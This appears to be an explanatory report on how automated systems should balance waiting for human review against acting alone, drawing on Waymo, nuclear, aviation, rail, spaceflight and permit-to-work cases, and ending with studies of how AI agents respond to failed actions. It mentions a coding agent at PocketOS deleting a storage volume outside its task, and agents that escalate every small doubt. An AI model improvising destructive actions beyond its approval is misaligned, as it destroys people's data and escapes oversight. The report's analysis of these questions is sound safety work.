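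Nobody outside Waymo knows how long the cars waited for answers. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic. The city has published some of the consequences in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). A disabled Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and another held up a public transit vehicle for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city warns that its staff were too busy to record every incident, and that the effects of the cars can be hard to separate from those of the power cut.

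More than 96% of the long stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In some cases it may have done so because a remote worker had confirmed that it was safe, so the figure doesn't show that the cars' requests for help were unnecessary. Waymo says it can't always tell whether a stopped car needed help unless an expert reviews the stop.

A backlog like this can form quickly. Suppose ten remote workers each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On an ordinary day they receive 12 a minute and the cars barely wait. If a power cut raises this to 30 a minute, the queue grows by ten cars a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front. Even if no more requests arrive, the workers need another 15 minutes to clear the queue. These numbers are invented, but San Francisco received most reports of blocked roads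 between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service.

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo (2026). One worker for every 43 cars can be enough if cars need help at different times, but in a power cut hundreds may need it at once. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, speculates that poor handling of the queue can also lengthen the delays. Some of the stuck robotaxis were blocking others, so a worker could approve a car that still had no way out. Waymo had not described how it assigns requests, so Smith could not confirm this.

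Philip Koopman, whose analysis of the Cruise crash appears above, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argued in *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) that the government should require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures.

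Waymo's own changes mainly reduce the number of confirmation requests. Its staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars enough context to cross dark signals with fewer confirmations. Staff also get an alert when requests about dark signals rise suddenly. In the invented example, halving the requests to 15 a minute would prevent the queue without extra workers. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations as a precaution during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. But fewer confirmations give people fewer chances to catch a mistake, and Waymo has not published how often its workers told a car to wait.

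California has since tightened its rules, as described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and local emergency officials can order cars out of an area electronically. The time limit would have helped the dispatchers on hold, but it does not cover requests from the cars.

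Smith also questions whether a car that pauses in a live traffic lane has reached a safe state. The industry calls this state a "minimal risk condition", and he wants the standard that defines it to set a minimum level of safety. A pause in the lane may be good enough for one car on a quiet street, but when hundreds of cars pause during an emergency, they block the routes that ambulances need.

Floods created the same problem. In May 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. In November, Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) described cars blocking junctions in San Francisco, apparently because they would not drive through water. Once a car had reached deep water, entering it and stopping in front of it were both bad options. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*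 (2026) reports that Waymo took a better option the following week, when forecasters expected more storms, by suspending the service in advance, at 4 a.m. on the Monday. A car parked at a depot is in a safe state, but the company has to send it there while the roads are still open.

### Three Mile Island

At Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant, operators interrupted an automatic response that was working. On 28 March 1979, one of the plant's reactors shut down after losing the water supply to its steam generators. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The American Nuclear Society explains that the operators believed the valve had closed because their instruments showed that a "close" signal had been sent. No instrument showed the valve's actual position.

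About two minutes into the accident, falling pressure automatically started pumps that force water into the reactor. The operators soon cut this flow back because the water level was rising in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the reactor's pressure. They concluded that the system had plenty of water, and their training had taught them not to let the tank fill up. But the level was rising because water was surging into the pressurizer on its way out through the open valve.

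The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes that the reactor vessel had no water-level instrument because it was always full in normal operation. Staff therefore relied on the pressurizer level instead. Their actions uncovered the core, and about half of it melted.

A crew at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had dealt with a similar failure in September 1977. *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* describes it from the view of Derivan, the supervisor on duty. A relief valve stuck open, and for the first 20 minutes the crew responded in almost the same way as the crew at Three Mile Island. Derivan then realised what was wrong, and the plant recovered. The case shows that a trained crew can take 20 minutes to correct a misdiagnosis. It doesn't prove that 20 minutes would have been soon enough at Three Mile Island, because Derivan's reactor had been running at only about 9% of full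 power and had much less heat to remove.

After the accident, the NRC issued a bulletin telling plants to make sure operators did not override automatic safety actions. Once low pressure had started the high-pressure pumps, operators had to leave them running until the plant met set conditions. For example, they could stop the pumps once two low-pressure pumps were each delivering more than 1,000 gallons a minute and the situation had been stable for 20 minutes. Operators could still intervene, but they needed specified evidence first, and a reassuring pressurizer level was not enough.

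### How long a reactor should manage without its operators

Designers must also decide how soon after a fault a plant may depend on a person to act. Operators have to notice the fault, work out its cause among dozens of alarms, choose a procedure and carry it out. If the danger grows faster than they can do this, the protection has to be automatic. ANSI/ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), an American industry standard, set criteria for deciding which safety actions a designer may leave to an operator.

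The Safety Assessment Principles of Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation call for automatic protection against faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes. Operators can use this time to find out what has happened. They may act earlier, but the plant's safety should not depend on their doing so.

A fixed time is partly a convention. The NRC's *Item B-17* records that the agency identified the need for a time criterion in 1978, when existing plants already relied on operators to respond to some events. In 1995, NRC staff proposed to settle the matter by endorsing a newer edition of the American standard. According to a later letter to the NRC, the agency's advisory committee objected because the standard's technical basis was not available for review.

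Measurements of real crews give some support to such limits. In simulator exercises, 24 groups of operators from three power companies generally responded within the times allowed by a draft American standard. But their speed did not vary systematically with the severity of the event, which the draft had used to set those times. Under the current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (2019), plants calculate and validate the time for each manual action. This takes more work than applying one number everywhere, but it can reveal an action that a crew cannot finish in time.

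NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) drew attention to the fact that plants were relying on a growing number of operator actions in place of automatic ones. A manual action may be cheaper than new equipment, but it makes the plant's safety depend on the crew diagnosing the fault correctly under stress.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, was crossing the Atlantic at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked its pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. France's air accident investigator, the BEA, published its final report in 2012.

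When the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was in steady, level flight. The crew could have kept it safe by holding the nose angle and engine power roughly constant while they worked through the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to almost 38,000 feet, slowed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. This took about a minute. The captain, who had been resting, returned to the cockpit about half a minute later. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

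The BEA concluded that the crew probably never understood that they had simply lost their airspeed readings, a fault that lasted about a minute. The autopilot's disconnection startled them, and no message on the displays identified the cause. Later, the stall warning became misleading. It stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the software rejected the data, and it could start again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

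The BEA looked at 13 other losses of airspeed readings on similar Airbus aircraft, and the crews kept control in all of them. So the crash isn't evidence that autopilots should never disconnect. This autopilot could not safely have continued as before, because it relied on the false airspeed readings.

Someone or something had to hold the aircraft steady without relying on airspeed readings. A simple automatic mode could in principle have kept the nose angle and power constant for a minute or two and displayed the reason. Designers would have to test such a mode in turbulence and during climbs and descents, where a constant setting may be wrong. Without it, disconnecting the autopilot left a surprised crew in control while the aircraft kept flying at high altitude.

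### Spacecraft that cannot pause

Most spacecraft have a safe mode for unexpected faults. The craft turns its solar panels towards the Sun, switches off equipment it doesn't need, and waits for instructions. This works well during the cruise between planets, because little changes while engineers on Earth study the problem.

A spacecraft arriving at a planet has to fire its engine to slow down and enter orbit, or it will fly past. NASA's press kit for Juno's arrival at Jupiter in July 2016 lists an engine firing of 35 minutes and a signal travel time to Earth of 48 minutes. If a fault had occurred at the start of the firing, the firing should already have ended by the time engineers could have learned of the fault, and their reply would have taken another 48 minutes to reach the spacecraft.

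Designers therefore change the fault responses for such a manoeuvre. In a typical arrangement, engineers:

1. switch off equipment and activities that could cause an unnecessary fault;
2. disable the responses that would normally interrupt the manoeuvre over a minor problem;
3. keep backup hardware ready, so that the software can switch to it;
4. save the craft's progress, so that after a computer restart it can resume the firing instead of waiting in safe mode;
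5. end the firing when the craft has slowed by the required amount, which makes up for time lost in an interruption.

NASA's Cassini spacecraft carried a second main engine that its software could use if the first failed during arrival at Saturn in 2004. Engineers rehearse arrival sequences like this on the ground with simulated faults, because nobody can make corrections during the real event.

Whether stopping is more dangerous than continuing can change during a mission. On 4 July 2015, ten days before it was due to fly past Pluto, NASA's New Horizons entered safe mode after its main computer became overloaded. Engineers had time to recover the spacecraft and lost only a few observations. For the flyby, they had programmed it to deal with faults and return to its planned sequence, because a day in safe mode then would have meant missing most of the observations it had travelled nine years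 to make.

Some faults should still stop the engine. In December 2010, Japan's Akatsuki spacecraft was firing its engine to enter orbit around Venus when it began to turn off course. Its computer ended the firing early, and Akatsuki flew past the planet. Engineers later concluded that a blocked valve had damaged the engine, so continuing might have destroyed the spacecraft, and stopping probably saved the mission. Akatsuki entered orbit five years later, in December 2015, using its smaller thrusters.

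### How long is it worth waiting?

The review rule for the valve compared the harm a review would prevent, p × L × q, with a fixed cost, C. That leaves out danger that grows during the wait. Suppose a review has a small fixed cost, c, and waiting does h dollars of harm a minute. If a person takes T minutes to respond, the total cost is c + h × T. Waiting for the person is then worthwhile if

T < (p × L × q − c) ÷ h

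T includes any time in a queue and the time the person needs to understand the situation, as well as the time to reply.

In a hypothetical case, a robotaxi has stopped at a traffic signal that has gone dark. Treating the signal as a four-way stop has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $50,000 collision. Review by a remote worker would prevent 80% of those collisions, for an expected saving of $40. The review costs $1, and the stopped car does $3 of harm a minute by blocking traffic, so the car should wait up to 13 minutes for the review.

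| What the car would do without an answer | Chance that it goes wrong | Harm from waiting, per minute | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the signal as a four-way stop | 0.1% | $3 | 13 minutes |
| The same, with an ambulance route nearby | 0.1% | $6 | 6.5 minutes |
| Improvise a route across the pavement | 10% | $3 | 22 hours |
| Treat the signal as a four-way stop, but with the car already parked | 0.1% | $0 | No limit |

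The car should ask when the queue is normal, but drive on using the tested response when the queue is 15 minutes, as in the earlier example. The number of requests determines T, and more requests may also raise h, since each additional blocked car leaves traffic with fewer ways round. A system that escalates every small doubt, as some AI agents do, can make the wait too long for the cases that need a person.

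In the formula, harm builds up steadily, but in practice there is often a deadline. For Juno, it was the last moment when the engine could still slow the spacecraft enough to enter orbit. Flight 447 had about a minute before it stalled. A person who cannot respond by the deadline cannot help, however good their judgement. Surprise also lowers q, the share of mistakes a reviewer would catch, so having a person in the cockpit or control room does not guarantee a useful review.

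| Case | Does danger grow during the wait? | How soon could a person respond well? | Was there a tested automatic response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Yes, especially with many cars stopped | Usually promptly, but not during the surge | Yes, the four-way stop |
| Three Mile Island | Yes, as water escaped | Not soon enough, though the crew was present | Yes, emergency cooling |
| Air France 447 | Yes, within seconds | Not before the stall | Not without reliable airspeed |
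| Orbit insertion | Yes, until the chance has passed | Over an hour and a half at Jupiter | Yes, the rehearsed sequence |
| PocketOS | Hardly at all | Whenever the developer was free | No |

### Tested responses and improvised ones

These cases support letting a system do whatever it thinks best less strongly than they may appear to. Engineers had analysed Three Mile Island's emergency cooling years before the valve stuck, and Juno's engineers had decided in advance which faults should interrupt the engine. Both groups had time to assess the risk properly, but nobody had assessed the PocketOS agent's decision to delete a volume beforehand. An improvised action is more likely to go wrong, which justifies a longer wait, as the table of waiting times shows.

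A planned response can still do harm, as Cruise's pull-over and Hitomi's emergency mode did. If a system can't get independent evidence that the response fits the actual situation before it must act, it has to choose the response that would do the least damage if its diagnosis is wrong.

Designers also have to make that choice in advance, because an emergency leaves no time to compare the options. They can rank the fallback actions for each stage of an operation and decide when to switch from one to the next. A robotaxi, for example, might first pull into a parking space and ask a remote worker for help. If the answer took too long, it would cross the intersection as if it were a four-way stop. It would stop in the lane only if both the road ahead and the way to the kerb were blocked. Fleet operators would need to review the time limit whenever they added cars or reduced the number of remote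 workers.

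## What do regulated industries require before a system acts again?

A fallback chosen in advance covers the first minutes after a failure. Someone must then decide whether the system may return to normal work. Regulators in several industries have set rules for this decision, which typically specify what triggers a hold, what evidence staff need to end it, and who may end it. The rules vary in how much evidence they require. For example, the EU's limit on repeated trades requires a designated person to switch an algorithm back on, but does not specify what that person must check.

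### Restarting a nuclear reactor

At the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, two circuit breakers supplied power to the equipment that held the control rods above the reactor core. If either breaker opened, the rods would fall into the core and stop the chain reaction. On 25 February 1983, while Unit 1 was starting up, the protection system sent an automatic shutdown signal, but neither breaker opened. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds later.

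The same breakers had failed three days earlier, but nobody noticed until staff investigated the second failure. According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report for Generic Letter 83-28, Item 1.1*, an operator had pressed the manual shutdown control on 22 February at almost the same moment as the automatic signal. The reactor shut down as expected, so staff believed the automatic system had worked and restarted the reactor.

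*The 1983 Salem ATWS Event*, from What is Nuclear, attributes both breaker failures to a sticking release mechanism, worn by improper maintenance. Because both breakers had this weakness, the second added little protection. The manual control worked because it also operated a separate release device. The NRC's *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Plant* warns that a reactor that fails to shut down can rupture its cooling system and melt its core.

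In July 1983 the NRC sent Generic Letter 83-28 to every American reactor operator. The cover letter, *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983), called for plants, before restarting after an unplanned shutdown, to understand fully what caused it and how their safety equipment responded. It also called for automatic shutdown signals to operate the second release device. Operators had 120 days to report, under oath, how far they already complied, and they had to give a safety reason for any measure they did not intend to adopt.

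NRC staff later drew up guidelines for these reviews, using the best features of the plants' own replies. Before anyone authorises a restart, the review should establish that:

1. the team knows the root cause and the sequence of events;
2. staff have corrected the cause, at least for the near term;
3. the main safety systems responded within their specified limits;
4. the review has not uncovered a new safety concern, such as a cause that occurs much more often than expected.

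The third condition addresses the mistake of 22 February. The reactor needed to shut down because water was low in a steam generator, but knowing that would not have revealed the faulty breakers. Staff also had to determine which action had shut the reactor down. They should have been able to tell from the recorded times of the automatic signal, the manual command and the opening of the breakers.

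Under the fourth condition, repetition counts as a warning. Suppose the plant's safety analysis predicts that a certain pump will cause one shutdown every ten years, and the pump causes two in one year. If the analysis were right, the chance of two or more in a year would be about 0.5%. Even if staff can fix the pump quickly each time, the analysis probably needs correcting.

Under the guidelines, a team of at least two people must agree to a restart. The team leader should be a manager at shift-supervisor level or above who holds, or has held, a senior operator's licence for the plant. The other should be the shift technical adviser or an engineer trained to analyse how reactors behave during disturbances. Either of them can block the restart until a review committee has considered the case. Staff must also preserve the physical evidence so that others can check the team's conclusions.

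If the team cannot find the cause, the case also goes to the committee. The guidelines don't specify what the committee must establish before it allows a restart, so a plant could restart without a known cause. A strict rule against this might keep a sound reactor shut down indefinitely, because some faults leave no trace. But the committee usually belongs to the plant's own organisation, which loses money while the reactor is off. The committee is independent of the staff who handled the event, but less clearly independent of the pressure to restart.

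Salem's procedure, which the NRC accepted, gave the final decision to the operations manager. A separate department also reviewed every shutdown, and the plant's review committee considered any case where the cause was uncertain or specified systems might not have performed properly.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not normally approve each reactor restart, but it can intervene after a serious failure. *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983) lists the issues the NRC examined at Salem, including operator training, maintenance testing, management and the late reporting of events. The NRC later wrote that it had examined the events carefully before allowing the restart. Its current inspection manual has a process for plants with significant performance or operational problems, in which the NRC identifies the necessary corrections and verifies them before restart.

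### Why a train driver must call the signaller

Britain's Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) applies a train's brakes if the train passes a protected signal at red or approaches it too fast. The railway's Rule Book then requires the driver to contact the signaller immediately. This matters because the driver sees the track and signals ahead, while the signaller can see on a panel which sections of track are occupied and which routes are set, and can stop other trains.

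On 18 August 2006, a freight driver skipped the call at Purley station, south of London. According to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) report *Signal T172 passed at danger at Purley station, Surrey* (2007), he had stopped his locomotive so close to his signal, which was on a gantry above the track, that he couldn't see it from his seat. When the signal for the next platform, which was at his eye level, turned green for a passenger train, he mistook it for his own and set off.

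The Train Protection and Warning System stopped the freight train 35 metres past the red signal. The passenger train had also started to move on a conflicting route, but its driver saw the danger and stopped before leaving the platform. The freight driver did not notice the passenger train. He restarted his controls and was moving again less than a minute after passing the signal. He then damaged a set of points (the movable rails at a junction) by driving through them while they were set for the passenger train.

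The signaller saw on his panel that the freight train was still moving, but he had no direct radio link to it, so he turned the next available signal red. The driver stopped there, about 1,500 metres beyond the signal he had missed, and learned of his mistake from the signaller over the trackside telephone.

The driver had 36 years' experience and knew that TPWS had applied the brakes. But he had twice seen it activate at Purley for no apparent reason, and he took this for another false alarm. He could also see green signals further along the route he expected to take. His earlier experience let him explain the braking without questioning his understanding of the situation. A call would have given him evidence from someone who didn't share his mistake about the signal.

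RAIB counted 22 cases since July 2001 in which drivers had reset TPWS and continued without permission. Drivers had done this after four (8%) of the most recent fifty activations at signals. In one of these cases, at Reading, the driver realised that he had passed a red signal but moved on because he thought his train would be safer elsewhere. He could not know whether the track ahead was clear without asking the signaller.

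The Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), an industry body, studied why drivers did this. RAIB's report describes several causes:

- TPWS often braked trains near speed restrictions and at the ends of platforms when drivers considered it unnecessary, which lowered their trust in it.
- The same flashing light could mean a TPWS activation or braking by an older warning system, and on some trains the panel was outside the driver's main field of view.
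- Reporting an activation required an immediate call and a written report. RSSB estimated that there were about three times as many activations as drivers correctly reported.
- The brakes could be released after 60 seconds whether or not the driver had called anyone, and drivers had found ways to shorten that wait.

The last cause is that TPWS enforced the stop but relied on the driver to obey the rule about calling the signaller. RAIB recommended changing technical standards so that the cab display would show when passing a red signal had triggered the system, and drivers could not use the locomotive's key to reset it early. Preventing early resets would restore the full minute's wait but would not ensure that drivers called the signaller.

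The industry also set out to reduce activations and the reporting burden. It relaxed some reporting requirements in 2005, planned to remove about 40% of the TPWS equipment at permanent speed restrictions, and adjusted the trigger speed at the ends of platforms. Removing unnecessary activations can make the hold more effective, because drivers who find most activations pointless learn to treat an important one as another nuisance. RSSB also ran a research project, *Justification of TPWS modifications identified in reset and continue research*, on panels that would help drivers distinguish the causes of braking.

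Even with these lapses, the risk from trains passing red signals fell by 92% between March 2001 and March 2007, mostly because of TPWS. RSSB attributed about 13% of the remaining risk, or about 1% of the original risk, to drivers who reset and continued.

Similar violations have continued. In 2015 the crew of a steam locomotive at Wootton Bassett cancelled automatic braking after their train had slowed by only about 8 mph, according to Rail Technology Magazine. RAIB's *Report 04/2021 Chalfont & Latimer* (2021) describes how a driver on London's Metropolitan line passed a red signal in June 2020, reset the brakes without permission, and continued towards a platform that another train already occupied.

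A driver can also get permission from the wrong person. In 2018, after a train passed a red signal near Bethnal Green, the signaller asked the driver to contact his company's control office. A controller there judged him fit to continue and told him to proceed, but he also needed the signaller's authority to move the train. The driver proceeded without first following the Rule Book's procedure. *Operational incident following signal passed at danger, Bethnal Green, 8 April 2018* suggests that he had misunderstood whose instructions to follow.

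Reporting an event promptly does not guarantee a sound review. *Two trains in the same signal section at South Wingfield* (2023) describes a driver who passed a red signal at speed because the signal before it had wrongly shown green. He called the signaller straight away. About 17 minutes later, the next train passed the same signal, which now showed yellow although the first train was still in the section beyond it. The second driver saw the first train's tail lights and stopped about 75 metres short. After an event like this, the review needs to cover the equipment as well as the driver.

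### Four other regimes

The same elements appear in rules for other hazardous work, but with different triggers.

| Regime | Trigger | Required hold | Evidence | Authoriser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Energy Department nuclear facilities (10 CFR 830.203) | A possible gap in the facility's safety analysis | Put or keep the facility in a safe condition | An evaluation of the situation's safety | The contractor, after sending the evaluation to the department. The department must approve actions that raise an unreviewed safety question |
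| Machinery in the EU (Regulation 2023/1230) | A stoppage, including an emergency stop | Releasing the emergency stop must not restart the machine | No investigation, but starting must not endanger anyone in the danger zone | The operator, by a deliberate action |
| US chemical plants (29 CFR 1910.119) | A proposed change, other than a like-for-like replacement | No change until the review is complete | Technical basis, safety effects, new procedures and duration | Whoever the plant's written procedure specifies |
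| Permits to work (HSE guidance HSG250) | A need to change how the job is done | Stop and cancel the permit | A new review of the precautions | The person who issues permits |

The Energy Department's rule applies when a contractor learns of a possible gap in a facility's safety analysis, even if no accident has happened. According to *Unreviewed safety question process* (FindLaw, 2025), the contractor running the facility must make it safe, notify the department, and determine whether the gap raises an unreviewed safety question. It must also submit a safety evaluation before lifting its restrictions. The paragraph on gaps doesn't explicitly require the department to approve this evaluation, but a separate paragraph requires approval for any action that involves an unreviewed safety question.

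The machinery regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires much less evidence. An operator can reset a jammed conveyor without writing a report. The rule mainly prevents a machine from starting when somebody releases the stop button while a hand is still in the mechanism. Machines in automatic mode may restart by themselves if this creates no hazard.

The chemical-plant rule covers processes with large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals. It exempts replacements that meet the original design specification, so a plant can fit an identical valve without a new review but needs one to fit a different type. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, wrote *Guidance on permit-to-work systems* (2005) for the petroleum, chemical and similar industries. A permit specifies the job, its location, the precautions and a time limit.

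The rules for reactors, trains and machines apply after a failure, while the chemical-plant rule and the permit system apply when an action is proposed. The difference matters for AI agents. The credential error at PocketOS was so ordinary that a rule triggered by serious failures probably would not have applied. A rule triggered by a change of plan should have covered the agent's next step, because deleting a storage volume was not part of the task.

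### Does approval of the original task cover the repair?

Under these regimes, approval covers a repair only if people have assessed it. Suppose a fitter has a permit to replace a leaking pump seal using hand tools. A bolt has seized, and the fitter wants to cut it off with a torch. The goal is still to replace the seal, but the permit's issuer did not consider the hazard of a flame near flammable residue. The engineering organisation TWI advises that a permit must be cancelled when the system of work needs to change, so that someone can reassess the precautions.

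If the permit had included a cold-cutting tool as a fallback for seized bolts, the fitter could have used it without asking, because the issuer would have assessed that method along with the rest of the job. So an approved plan can allow for failure without letting workers improvise.

IT departments make a similar distinction when they change live systems. Staff can usually make a standard change, such as a routine password reset, under a standing approval. A normal change needs its own assessment and approval, and an emergency change goes through a faster version of that process. Larger changes usually have a back-out plan, which explains how and when to restore the old arrangement.

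Suppose engineers have approval to move a shop's order database to a new server between midnight and 4 a.m., while the shop is closed. If the new database fails its tests, they will restore the midnight copy on the old server before the shop reopens at 4.

| What the engineer wants to do | Covered by the approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the midnight copy at 2:30 a.m. | Yes | This is the assessed fallback, and no orders have arrived |
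| Restore the midnight copy at 5 a.m. | No | It would erase orders placed since 4 a.m. |
| Delete old files to make room on the new server | No | Nobody has checked what depends on those files |

As the second row shows, an approval can lapse even when the engineer follows the plan exactly, because the conditions for the action have changed. At Knight Capital, any earlier approval to remove the new code would have lapsed this way once the flagged orders were arriving. The same reasoning supports rechecking an AI agent's authority just before each consequential action.

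The Energy Department has a formal test for whether a change goes beyond the existing analysis. According to the department's *Unreviewed Safety Question (USQ)*, a question exists if the change:

- could make a known accident or equipment malfunction more likely or more serious;
- could create a different type of accident from any already analysed;
- could reduce a safety margin;
- shows that the analysis may be inadequate.

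According to a DOE guide, a significant purpose of the test is to determine whether the department or the contractor may approve the change. The test is about what *could* happen, so a contractor can't avoid it by arguing that an accident is unlikely. By this standard, using a torch on the pump and deleting the files both need new approval. But a cautious reviewer could find a remote possibility of an accident in almost any repair, so the test works best where there is already a good safety analysis to compare the repair with.

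The Flixborough disaster in England showed the danger of an improvised repair. In March 1974, staff at a chemical works found a crack in one of six connected reactors. They removed that reactor and joined its neighbours with a temporary bypass pipe. Nobody calculated the forces on the bent pipe, and the only drawing was a chalk sketch on the workshop floor. The bypass failed on 1 June, and the escaping vapour exploded and killed 28 people. Permission to run the original six reactors did not show that the pipe replacing one of them was safe.

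A requirement for new approval can also tempt people to work around it. Hydro Tasmania (2026), an Australian power company, accepts in its permit procedure that the process will sometimes seem "overly cumbersome, ineffective or inefficient". Staff may propose an alternative, but they must get it approved before the work starts and submit documents such as a risk assessment and the other options they considered. This lets them depart from the procedure legitimately, but it would be too slow for a fault that grows by the minute.

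A new plan needs a risk assessment as well as a signature. HSE's *Why are permit to work systems important?* warns that issuing a permit does not by itself make a job safe and is no substitute for a robust risk assessment. Permits can pile up at the start of a shift, so HSE also recommends spreading out requests or providing more authorisers at busy times. Waymo's remote workers faced a similar surge in requests during the San Francisco power cut.

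### What the EU AI Act requires after a serious incident

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires companies to reassess risk after harm has occurred. The provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it, must report serious incidents to the national authorities. Under the Act, these include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

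The provider normally has 15 days after learning of the incident to report it, but only 10 days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The NRC's guidelines also protect evidence that a hasty repair could destroy.

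Article 73 formally applies from 2 August 2026. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed part of it, but Article 73 is outside that part. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that provisions not already in force and not postponed began to apply on 2 August.

However, the duty covers only high-risk systems, and most of the rules for those systems have been postponed. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into certain regulated products. The postponed rules appear to include those that classify a system as high-risk. If so, Article 73 may have little practical effect before December 2027, even though it is formally in force.

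Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendment also changed the rules so that the EU's AI Office will receive the reports for the systems it supervises. These include systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model.

Article 73 does not govern what an agent does after a failed command. It does not limit retries, require approval for an improvised correction, or by itself require the provider to stop the system during the investigation. Under a duty in Article 26 that the amendment postponed, organisations using a high-risk system will have to suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. An ordinary coding agent, like the one at PocketOS, is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so even Article 73's reporting duty would probably not apply to it.

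Article 73 could still improve later systems. If an investigation showed that an agent often mistakes production for staging, for example, the provider could change the agent's permissions. But the provider would only learn this after a serious incident. A rule meant to prevent the first incident would have to apply between the failed action and the correction, as the call to the signaller does.

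### Columbia and the danger of familiar failures

All these regimes depend on somebody recognising that the trigger has occurred. The loss of the space shuttle Columbia shows how an organisation can stop recognising it. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Hot gas entered the damaged wing as the shuttle returned to Earth on 1 February. Columbia broke up, and all seven astronauts died.

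The *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003) traced how NASA came to accept foam strikes. The shuttle's original design requirements did not permit the tank to shed debris that could hit the orbiter, yet the board found photographic evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with usable images. As the shuttles kept returning safely, NASA increasingly treated the damage as a maintenance issue between flights.

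NASA's terminology helped this happen. The agency called a problem "in-family" if staff had experienced, analysed and understood it before, and "out-of-family" if it was new or outside the expected range. This is a sensible way to direct attention if staff understand the familiar problems. NASA had plenty of experience with foam but did not know exactly why large pieces came off, or what damage one could do to the wing's leading edge.

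In October 2002 a large piece came off the same part of the tank and damaged equipment on one of the booster rockets. Managers did not classify this as an in-flight anomaly, a category that would have required a formal resolution. They asked for an analysis of the cause but launched two more missions, the second of them Columbia's, before the analysis was due.

After Columbia's launch, engineers who saw film of debris hitting the wing wanted pictures of it in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The engineers assessed the damage with a computer model based on tests with far smaller pieces of debris. The board concluded that the engineers had to show that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have required evidence that it was safe. The NRC's restart guidelines do require evidence of safety, because the review team must establish that the safety systems worked.

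Past successes gave weak support for NASA's confidence. The board identified six earlier missions that had lost large pieces of foam from the same place. If each such loss had a one-in-five chance of destroying a shuttle, six safe returns in a row would still occur about 26% of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26), so they could not rule out a very high risk. The repeated foam loss was also evidence that the tank did not meet its requirements.

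A rule triggered only by a change of plan would have missed this problem, because NASA kept launching the same design. A rule triggered by failure would have worked only if managers had counted foam loss as a failure. The NRC's fourth condition would have been more useful, because it treats a cause that recurs more often than expected as a reason for independent review. The drivers who reset TPWS made a mistake similar to NASA's. They had seen so many harmless activations that they discounted the one that mattered.

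Familiarity can still justify acting without a review, as it does for reclosers on power lines. But NASA had neither a reliable explanation for the foam loss nor a limit on how much damage it could do.

The board recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority with the power to decide which events counted as anomalies and a budget that did not depend on the shuttle programme's schedule. Such an authority would probably order some delays that turned out to be unnecessary. But when the managers responsible for the launch schedule also decide whether a failure is familiar, they can avoid a review by calling it familiar.

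An automated system can apply part of this safeguard by tracking how often each type of unexpected outcome occurs and stopping when it exceeds the expected rate. Engineers need to set that rate from the original safety analysis. If the system updates it from recent experience alone, the expected rate will rise along with a growing problem, and the system will never stop for it.

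## How do AI agents behave after an action fails?

Software can count an agent's failures, but the agent still chooses what to do after each one. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway's engineer claimed that agents tend to keep going where a person would stop. Several research groups have since used sandboxes, which are isolated computer systems, to make agents' actions fail and record what the agents do next.

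### The first response to a failure

In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 1,106 tasks that each required several software tools. The researchers deliberately made the tools unreliable, so a tool could time out, lose part of the agent's request, rename a field in its reply or contradict another tool. Every task could still be solved, but the best model completed only 51% of them.

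After the first failed call, every model most often called the same tool again, in 44% to 76% of runs depending on the model. Fewer than 12% of runs ended at that point. Some of the repeated calls may have used corrected inputs rather than being exact retries.

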